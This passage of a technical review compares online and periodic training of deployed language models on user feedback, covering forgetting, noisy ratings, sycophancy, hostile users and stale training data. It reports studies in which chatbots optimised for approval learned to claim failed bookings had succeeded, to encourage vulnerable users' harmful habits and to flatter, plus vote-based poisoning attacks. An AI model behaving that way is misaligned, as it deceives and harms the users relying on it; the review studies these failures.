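Researchers tested online learning from bandit feedback in machine translation before large language models existed. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, adapted a French-to-English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary. For each sentence, the system sampled one translation, received a score for it and updated its weights. A program simulated the feedback by comparing the translation with a human translation that the system could not see. The BLEU score rose from 0.258 to 0.271, compared with 0.285 for a system tuned on correct translations of news commentary. Training used over four million scores, from 100 passes through 43,194 sentences, which is more than most translation users would ever give.

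The researchers showed that the update is unbiased and that it converges if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, for example as $1/t$. Convergence means that the slope approaches zero, which may happen at a solution that is not the best one. The proof also assumes that the sentences keep coming from the same distribution, so an operator who chooses online updates because customers' questions change can't rely on it. A learning rate that shrinks towards zero would also eventually stop the system from following those changes.

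A year later, Amazon and Heidelberg University organised a competition with stricter rules, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Systems trained mostly on news had to translate about 1.3 million German product descriptions into English. They received each sentence only after submitting a translation of the previous one, and got one simulated score per sentence. The main measure was the total score over the whole sequence, so a system's experimental translations counted too.

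| System | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Older statistical system, no learning | 229,622 |
| The same with online learning, best of three versions | 225,535 |
| Neural system, no learning | 222,066 |
| The same with online learning | 237,663 |
| The same with online learning and a baseline | 212,703 |
| Neural system trained beforehand on similar text | 248,333 |
| Neural system trained on correct translations of product text | 780,580 |

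Online learning helped only one of these systems, by 7%, and choosing better training text in advance helped more. The baseline lowered the neural system's total, although it had been useful in earlier experiments. The successful online learner also practically stopped exploring and learning partway through the competition. After 700,000 sentences, it began lowering its temperature by 1% per sentence and multiplying its learning rate by the falling temperature each time. By this formula, the learning rate fell below 1% of its previous value within about 30 sentences.

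### Forgetting earlier skills

Long incremental runs can fail even when each step is correct on average. The best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. Both tasks use the same weights, so an update computed only from questions about routers can worsen answers about billing.

Several recent studies compare how much different training methods make language models forget. All of them use automatic rewards or fixed training data, not live human feedback. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies to imitate correct answers from elsewhere (supervised fine-tuning) and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each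 answer's reward with the group's average. A program rewarded correct answers. As the models improved at the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all their performance on six unrelated tests, while the supervised fine-tuning models lost a lot.

The researchers explain the difference by how far the policy moves from its starting point. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and grows as they differ:

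$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the starting policy $\pi_0$ gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last two are correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers it samples. In the idealised case the researchers analyse, it ends with 75% on the second answer and 25% on the third. This keeps their original 3:1 ratio and gives a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy. Fine-tuning on examples that always use the third answer gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.30.

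In a small experiment with images, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. The researchers measured the divergence on the new task and averaged over the original policy's outputs. This is the reverse of the formula above, and they chose it because it predicted forgetting slightly better. In the image experiment, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original policy. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the original policy matters more than the algorithm.

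*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in models with up to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions, one Llama model gained 11.1 percentage points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 points on others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. A simpler policy gradient method also caused little forgetting, so the researchers attribute the difference to on-policy data. Fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers only at the start of each pass through the data. A system that updates periodically may therefore avoid much of the forgetting without updating after every reaction.

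Results from 2026 are less reassuring. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests relied on old datasets, which the models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained models that handle both text and images on five recent tasks in sequence. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 70.1% when tested on each task right after learning it, but 55.9% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence.

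Average scores can hide the largest losses. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-and-image model on questions from medical books until it answered 99.8% of them correctly. Its score for counting objects in pictures fell by 67%, but the average over all other tests barely changed because unrelated skills improved. Text-only models forgot far less. These findings may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues tested text-only models and reported averages.

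On-policy data also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its existing abilities. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a solution, and corrects every token the model writes without that information. The model trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. It learned the first two faster than with GRPO, but by the end its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9%, from 48.9% before any training. Another version's score fell almost to zero. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

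### Ways to limit forgetting

A common protection is to penalise distance from a reference model, usually the one from which training began:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers normally compute the penalty on the training prompts. This is a weakness because a chatbot trained on router questions can stay close to the reference on those questions while its billing answers drift. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues found that it made new tasks harder to learn without reliably preserving performance on old ones.

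Kumar and colleagues apply a similar penalty using random text. Before training, they record the original model's predictions for 1,280 sequences of random tokens, and during training they penalise departures from those predictions. Across nine combinations of three tasks and three model sizes, the largest loss on any test ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. Every other method they tried on all nine lost at least 36% on some test. Random text works because it reveals changes in the model's general behaviour, even when it doesn't resemble a real question.

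Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into each update. In a small experiment by the same researchers, an image classifier's accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7% after it learned a task with handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed at 86.6% with replay and 86.4% with random inputs. But replay needs stored data for every skill at risk, and an operator may have to delete customers' conversations. Training on more general material is not a reliable substitute, since *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent difference in forgetting between general and legal training data.

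Smaller steps also reduce forgetting, but they slow learning. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a learning rate one tenth as large reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

A more selective option is to restrict only the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues identify these weights by how far they moved during those tasks, then penalise further movement. This raised the final average from 55.9% to 67.3%, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 56.2%. The method did less well when Kumar and colleagues adapted it to training on a single task. Their largest model lost 64.7% on one test after training on the medical questions with this method, more than it lost with plain GRPO.

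If an update weakens a model's other skills, developers can partly restore them using a saved checkpoint. In *Denser ≠ Better*, self-distillation on mathematics lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. Averaging the weights from before and after self-distillation raised the score to 62.3%, but the model lost some of its gains in mathematics.

### Losing the ability to learn

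Long incremental runs can also cause loss of plasticity, even in a model that keeps its old skills. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of image tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

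The same decline occurred in reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task had not changed. The network's weights had kept growing, and most of its units had become dormant, or almost never active, which left few units that could still adapt.

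Replay doesn't address this problem, because the network has lost its ability to learn, not just particular knowledge. Penalising large weights helped, as did shrink and perturb. Continual backpropagation, introduced in the same study, resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step and maintained the ability to learn throughout the image experiments. Estimates by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge suggest that large language models probably lose this ability much later.

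### Collapse under one-sided feedback

Online learning can also go wrong when almost all feedback is of one kind, which tends to happen as a system improves. In Suhr and Artzi's card game, positive feedback was about four times as common as negative feedback in the first round and thirteen times as common in the last.

Suppose customers give a thumbs up to everything the router chatbot writes, so the ratings carry no information about which answer is better. Without a baseline, every update still makes the shown answer more likely. If chance favours answer A early on, customers see it more often and the system reinforces it more often, so the policy can drift until it shows almost nothing else. A running-average baseline prevents this because the average rises to 1, the value of a thumbs up, and the updates shrink to zero.

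Feedback that is mostly negative causes a different problem. Each update lowers the probability of the answer shown without indicating which answer should become more likely, and in a language model the lost probability may go to nonsense. The penalty for moving away from a reference model helps by pulling the policy back towards fluent text.

Operators can also balance the examples they sample. If a store holds 130 positive reactions and 10 negative ones, a training batch can include ten of each. The rare negative reactions are worth keeping. In a second experiment by Suhr and Artzi, a version that discarded them reached 76.8% accuracy in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the version that used them. But equal sampling gives each negative reaction 13 times the weight of a positive one, which biases the average step and means a few careless clicks can push the model away from good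 answers.

If the policy collapses anyway, the operator can return to a saved checkpoint. Detecting the collapse requires regular tests on a fixed set of questions, because the live ratings may not reveal it. The polite customers, for example, would give the chatbot a perfect score throughout its collapse.

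## Which schedule copes better with noisy, biased or hostile feedback?

Collecting feedback in batches helps against some kinds of misleading feedback and hardly at all against others. A customer who presses the wrong button makes a random error, and such errors tend to cancel out over many votes. If most customers prefer flattering answers, that bias stays in the average however many of them vote. People who downvote correct answers on purpose can also choose when and how often to do it.

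### Random error and step size

Suppose 70% of customers approve of one of the router chatbot's answers, and the operator estimates this share by averaging votes, with a thumbs up counted as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. A single vote has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the average of 100 votes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/100}$, or about 0.046. The estimate will be within about five percentage points of the true share roughly two times in three.

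An online system can keep a running estimate $m$ and adjust it after every vote $v_t$:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha\,(v_t - m_{t-1}).$$

With a constant step of $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate never settles. Its long-run spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} \times 0.21} \approx 0.105,$$

more than twice the standard error of the batch. But it reacts quickly. If a faulty router update suddenly changes the approval rate, each vote removes 10% of the remaining error on average, so half the error disappears after about 7 votes.

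A step of about 0.02 gives the same spread as the batch and halves the error after about 35 votes. With batches of 100, halving the error takes 50 to 150 votes, depending on where in the batch the change falls. The estimate is updated only when a batch is complete, and the batch in progress mixes votes from before and after the change.

The step can also shrink as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of votes so far. The running estimate then equals the plain average of the votes. For example, if a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, two thumbs up followed by a thumbs down give estimates of 1, 1 and 2/3.

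| Method | Typical error | Votes needed to halve the error after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100 | 0.046 | 50 to 150 |
| Constant step of 0.1 | 0.105 | 7 |
| Constant step of 0.02 | 0.046 | 35 |
| Step of $1/t$, after 100 votes | 0.046 | 100 |

Updating after every vote is therefore not noisier in itself. The step size determines how much noise remains and how fast the estimate follows a change. A language model's learning rate involves the same trade-off, except that a noisy online step also affects which answers people see and rate next. Noise in a stored batch does not affect users until the next release.

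Random errors also make good and bad answers look more alike. If one vote in ten is a mistake, an answer that 90% of customers like gets 82% approval, and an answer that 50% like stays at 50%. The better answer still scores higher, but the operator needs about 1.8 times as many votes to be equally sure that it is better.

### How reliable are human ratings?

Human ratings of language contain a lot of error. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had students judge German-to-English machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between pairs of translations. Agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the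 choices.

Standardising each student's scores raised the alpha of the ratings to 0.28. The researchers had also shown each student some translations twice, and they dropped students who often contradicted themselves. This left only eight of the sixteen raters and five of the fourteen choosers, but raised alpha to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices, the figures given in the 2020 review by Kreutzer and colleagues. Dropping the most disputed translations instead kept at least 70% of the material, but raised alpha only to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for choices.

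Even so, a reward model trained on ratings of just 800 translations helped improve a translation system by more than one BLEU point.

These corrections require several ratings from the same person, so the operator has to store some of each rater's history before applying them. This is a reason to delay a new rater's votes, but not to retrain the whole model in batches. An online system could hold back each new rater's first twenty votes, check them for consistency and then learn from that person's votes as they arrive.

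Storing feedback doesn't help if the ratings contain no useful information. In the eBay experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 translated product titles that shoppers had already rated. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the shoppers' ratings was close to zero (−0.05), although the experts barely agreed with each other either. Shoppers gave the title for a packet of bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. Three other experts looked at 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation.

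The researchers then trained one model on the real ratings and another on randomised ones, using the DPM objective. Both reached a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below the original model's. This is some evidence against the advice that offline updates suit noisy feedback, because the researchers had plenty of stored ratings and time to process them, but the model learned nothing useful from the star ratings.

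### How much noise can online learning tolerate?

In their 2020 review, Kreutzer and colleagues cite simulations of online learning by Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) to illustrate how badly translation systems handle noise in human feedback. But in the introduction to their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen and colleagues write that realistic noise did not significantly reduce performance.

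Their detailed results lie between these descriptions. They updated working translation systems after every 64 sentences, using one score per sentence. A program calculated each score from a human translation and then added noise. To make the noise realistic, they studied 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80.

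Without noise, the German-to-English system improved by 2.82 points on the sentence-level measure that served as its reward. Noise with a fifth of the variance of human ratings made no difference, but noise with the full variance cut the gain by about 30%, to roughly 2 points. Coarse scores did little harm if the scale had at least six levels, and the systems still improved when scores could only be 0 or 1. Extremely harsh raters reduced the gain by as much as 35%.

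Human-level noise therefore slowed online learning but didn't prevent it. However, the simulation made learning easier by keeping the noisy scores correct on average, so they still guided the system toward better outputs. The eBay ratings apparently did not, which would explain why offline learning failed there while online learning succeeded in the simulation.

Noise can also do more damage in testing than in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two answers was more engaging. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen vote per pair. On test pairs with unanimous votes, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. On test pairs with a single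 vote each, the model trained on unanimous pairs scored 59%, the same as before training.

A noisy test had hidden a real improvement, and it could just as easily hide a decline. Operators need some carefully checked test data under either schedule, and periodic updates leave a pause in which to use it. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need more consistent training labels.

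### Feedback in ordinary conversations

People also react to a chatbot's answer in their next message, for example by praising it or rephrasing the request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such reactions in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, people compare anonymous chatbots. In WildChat, they get free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

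Interpreting these messages adds another source of error. The researchers had a language model label each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. It was right 55% of the time on conversations they had labelled by hand. They then trained two models with KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. The table gives scores on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, harder ones (WildBench).

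| Model | Feedback | Short questions | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | none | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna | WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral | none | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral | WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Offline training on stored logs improved the weaker model, Mistral, but barely helped Vicuna, which got worse on difficult questions.

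In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random selection. In LMSYS, many of them were attempts to make the chatbot break its safety rules, and people encouraged it when it complied. *WildReward* (2026) reports that people in WildChat also react negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a request. Adding a check for justified refusals improved its reward model. Such a check probably fixes only a small part of the noise, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common after praise as after criticism.

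### Shared bias

Collecting more feedback does not correct a bias, such as a tendency to praise unsafe answers. Suppose a customer blames the internet provider for a slow connection when the real cause is an old cable. A correct answer gets 60% approval, and an answer that wrongly agrees with the customer gets 75%. With ten votes on each answer, the wrong one wins about 77% of the time if a coin toss decides ties, and with 100 votes on each, it wins about 99% of the time.

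For an estimate from $n$ independent votes with variance $\sigma^2$ and a shared bias $b$, the average squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A larger batch reduces only the second term. Smaller steps in an online system have the same limitation.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to affirm what users thought or felt even when this conflicted with the facts or with good judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

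OpenAI trained the update in advance rather than through live learning, then tested it and tried it on a small share of users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

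The tests before release did not prevent the problem. The model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial probably had the same bias as the new reward. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

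The bias towards agreement appears at more than one company. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A theoretical paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), shows that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers. Neither finding depends on how often the model is updated.

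Evidence is mixed on whether models are already sycophantic before RLHF. If they are, restarting from the original weights would not remove the sycophancy. Even if they aren't, retraining on the same ratings would bring it back. Replacing people with automated graders may not solve the problem either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), training amplified sycophancy when the grading instructions expressed values such as courtesy and support through agreement or a reluctance to correct the user.

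Real users' ratings can also favour answers that may harm those users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude and flagged conversations that had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, for instance by encouraging excessive reliance on the assistant. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This may reflect a weakness of short-term feedback, but the paper also acknowledges that some people may really want to defer to an assistant.

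### Optimising for approval

Repeated training on approval can turn a mild bias into a strategy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated periodic updates in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, language models playing users talked to the latest chatbot and gave it a thumbs up or down, and the researchers used KTO to train the next version on these reactions. The first version was a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights.

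In one scenario, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel.

Another scenario involved people who wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to encourage these users and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% of the feedback offered little protection because the chatbot was given a description of each user and could learn a separate response for the vulnerable ones.

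Filtering helped in some scenarios. The researchers asked another language model to identify harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about harmful habits, but it improved scores on standard safety benchmarks, making the model look safer than it was.

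The researchers simulated these users and accept that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of easily influenced users, but not how often this happens in practice.

Feedback can train a model badly even when people are only being polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested nightly updates on a small language model that attempted 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a separate judge model had classified as successful based on the user's reactions.

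An early version of the judge scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version accepted only 2.9% of negative reactions in a test on stored data, but in a simulated shop it still scored polite ways of giving up as approval. Three of five runs there collapsed after training on such examples on the first night. Over 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the training examples strongly predicted the final result (correlation −0.81).

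The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. The examples remained clean, but there were too few of them, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work.

Interpreting people's reactions more accurately can't make up for information they lack. In customer service tasks, customers could not see whether the model had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the model.

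### Deliberate manipulation

Hostile users can exploit the step size in online updates. Suppose 90% of ordinary customers like answer B, and a group then gives it 20 thumbs down in a row. A running estimate with a step size of 0.1 falls from 0.90 to 0.11. If the same 20 votes arrive in a batch with 80 ordinary ones, the average is 0.72, still well above answer A's 0.50.

The running estimate would climb back to about 0.80 after another 20 ordinary votes. But a system that doesn't explore would switch to A after the attack and get no more votes on B, so a short attack could have a lasting effect.

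Batching offers no such advantage against a sustained attack. If hostile users cast one vote in five every day, both methods give an average of about 0.72. Limiting each account's influence works better. If the 20 hostile votes came from one account and counted as a single vote, the batch average would be 0.89. An online system can apply the same limit by recording which accounts have already voted.

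Microsoft's Tay, the best-known case of an attack on a chatbot, is good evidence that hostile users arrive quickly but weak evidence about online training. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Kreutzer and colleagues mention Tay in a footnote to their warning against online updates. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not publish a technical account of how Tay learned. Some of the worst posts only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no change to a model's weights.

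Later research looked for ways to recognise such users. *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested methods on a mix of feedback from helpful users and trolls. Methods that used each user's whole record worked best, because trolls tend to misbehave more than once. As with unreliable raters, the operator has to wait for a record to build up, and someone who opens a new account for each attack never builds one.

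Attackers can also plant content through votes. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user who could only write prompts and rate answers changed what a model said to other people. The planted material included false facts and insecure code. The attack worked through later training on collected votes, so storing the feedback first did not prevent it. Large batches may offer little protection on obscure subjects, since few honest users will vote on them.

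A more encouraging result comes from *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026). An AI agent learned from simulated users' scores and written comments, and its test score rose from 21.3 to 29.0 even when the comments on 80% of tasks were deliberately misleading, though the numerical scores remained accurate. With accurate feedback, the agent reached 32.6 after 300 tasks, while a version without user feedback reached 28.2. The method limited the damage from the misleading comments, but they still removed most of the benefit of feedback.

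### What filtering, delay and rollback can catch

Filters work best against feedback that looks unusual, such as a burst of votes from one account or ratings from someone who keeps contradicting themselves. They work less well against a bias that most users share, since that feedback looks normal. Filters based on agreement can make such a bias worse, because they may remove ratings from the few people who objected to a flattering answer.

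Delay is most useful when it gives the operator time to find out whether the chatbot's answers helped. A customer may thank the chatbot for router advice that doesn't work, but a week later the operator can check whether the router is still dropping its connection. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. An operator who waits a week and then trains on the original thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gains only a larger batch.

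It also helps to have a second measure that training doesn't use directly. Nie and colleagues saw the value of this after a live test of the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. The new version made almost no difference to how many people used the characters, and those who did used them 2.9% less. A reward model based on users' conversations had rated this version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but another based on conversations with internal testers had done so only 43.7% of the time.

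The team now treats a large gap between the two as a warning and aims to keep the preference for a new version below 65%. Later versions improved engagement again. But both reward models predict what people find engaging, so they could miss a fault that users and testers both enjoy.

Rolling back an update limits the damage once someone has noticed the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and the rollback could not undo the advice that some of them had already received.

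Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint leaves ratings of the faulty version in the feedback log, and the next update will learn from them unless the operator removes them or gives them less weight. After a slow attack, the operator may have no recent clean checkpoint and have to retrain from the stored log.

Kreutzer and colleagues worry about hostile and unrepresentative feedback, which is a good reason to check a model before customers use it. But a model can learn from every vote on a private server and still go through the same checks before a weekly release. This would protect customers from a sudden attack about as well as weekly batch updates would, provided the operator keeps the log and regular checkpoints.

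## How long does feedback take to change a deployed model, and what does delay cost?

A customer who gives a thumbs down to a bad answer about a router may get the same answer a week later. The rating can't change what customers see until the operator has collected enough ratings, trained the model on them, tested the updated model and released it.

### The parts of the delay

If an operator closes a batch of ratings at midnight every Saturday and finishes releasing the new version at noon on Monday, a rating takes about five days on average to affect the deployed model.

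| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Customer reads the answer and reacts | 5 minutes |
| Rating waits for the batch to close | 3.5 days on average |
| Training | 4 hours |
| Testing | 24 hours |
| Release to all customers | 8 hours |

A rating takes between a day and a half and eight and a half days to reach the deployed model, depending on how long before the weekly deadline it arrives. Training twice as fast would save only two hours. Closing the batch every night would save three days on average, but each update would use 200 new ratings instead of 1,400. Customers would also always be rating a version one or two updates behind the one in training, because each release finishes 36 hours after its batch closes.

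How long feedback takes to arrive depends on what the operator wants to know. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains a code-completion model on live feedback. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But it may take a week to find out whether advice about a router has stopped a connection from dropping, and more computing power won't shorten that wait.

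The delay between receiving feedback and updating the model is separate from the time a user waits for an answer. A chatbot can reply in two seconds even if a complaint takes three months to change its behavior. The two waits are the same only when people change a model and watch for the result, as they do with interactive topic models. Some systems avoid the update delay by storing a correction and adding it to later prompts, without changing the model's weights.

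### What a day of delay is worth

Until feedback changes the model, customers keep getting the old answers. In the earlier example, showing answer B to 80% of customers instead of 20% raised approval from 58% to 82%. With 200 ratings a day, each day of delay means 48 fewer thumbs up, or 240 fewer over five days.

Delay also gives the operator time to check an update. If a bad update lowered approval by the same 24 percentage points and stayed live for a week before anyone noticed, the operator would lose 336 thumbs up. A day of testing that catches every bad update is then worthwhile if more than one update in eight is bad. The case for testing is stronger in practice, because most updates improve a model by far less than 24 points, so delaying them loses fewer thumbs up, and because some mistakes do more harm than the lost thumbs up reflect. Neither reason justifies leaving ratings unread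 in a queue for days.

Delay also means that the feedback is about an older model. By the time the ratings reach the training system, the model may have changed so much that it would rarely give the answers people rated.

### How old can training data be?

Most measurements of this effect come from research on making RLHF faster. In a synchronous system, the model writes a batch of answers, and training updates the weights before the model writes more, so some processors are idle at every stage. An asynchronous system writes and trains at the same time on separate processors, so training always uses answers generated with slightly older weights.

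Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how much it matters if training data comes from older weights. They trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts. Each model wrote enough summaries for $N$ updates, then trained on them one batch at a time. At $N=1$, every summary came from the current weights, while at $N=64$, the last update used summaries that were 63 updates old. A reward model scored the summaries during training, and a larger model judged how often the final summaries beat human-written ones.

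The win rate fell as $N$ rose, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. With PPO, old data mostly slowed learning. The policy took longer to reach a given win rate but drifted just as far from its starting point.

Online DPO handled old data best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. In this method, the policy writes two answers, the reward model picks the better one, and training makes the policy favour that answer over the other. Larger policies also handled old data better, but larger reward models did not help.

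The researchers then ran a truly asynchronous system in which training was one update behind. A chatbot with 8 billion weights beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, as often as one trained synchronously, and training took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model reached 52.6% accuracy after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training.

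A lag of one update therefore did no measurable harm, and later work suggests that somewhat longer lags are also harmless. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested a system that sends new weights to the processors generating answers after every update, even if they are in the middle of an answer. It worked best with a maximum lag of eight updates. An alternative that generated large batches in advance reached about the same final performance but needed more computation.

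At longer lags, the choice of algorithm matters more. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small model learned mathematics from answers written by a copy of itself that received new weights only every 128 updates. With GRPO, the model reached 39.0% accuracy. Capped importance weights, similar to those Suhr and Artzi used, raised this to 40.7%. A method designed for old data reached 46.4%, practically the same as with a lag of eight updates.

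Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain why weighting alone can fail. As the policies move apart, a few answers get enormous weights and dominate the update. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size. For answers with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1.2, so the update is almost as noisy as if it used a single answer. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and choose a baseline that minimises the variance. Their training remained stable with answers generated 128 updates earlier.

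With a suitable method, old data may work as well as new data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an algorithm designed to train on older answers matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation. The algorithm also needed fewer new answers because it could reuse the ones it had.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag into updates made while the model is still writing an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits in a queue. Allowing a larger total lag slowed early learning in an 8-billion-parameter model. With live users, the time in the queue would also include waiting for a reaction and for the batch to close, so it would usually account for most of the lag.

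### Why slower cycles need smaller steps

How outdated an answer is depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, because a large update changes the policy more than a small one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, which send the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes answers. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, on mathematics problems and recorded when the reward suddenly collapsed. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before collapse.

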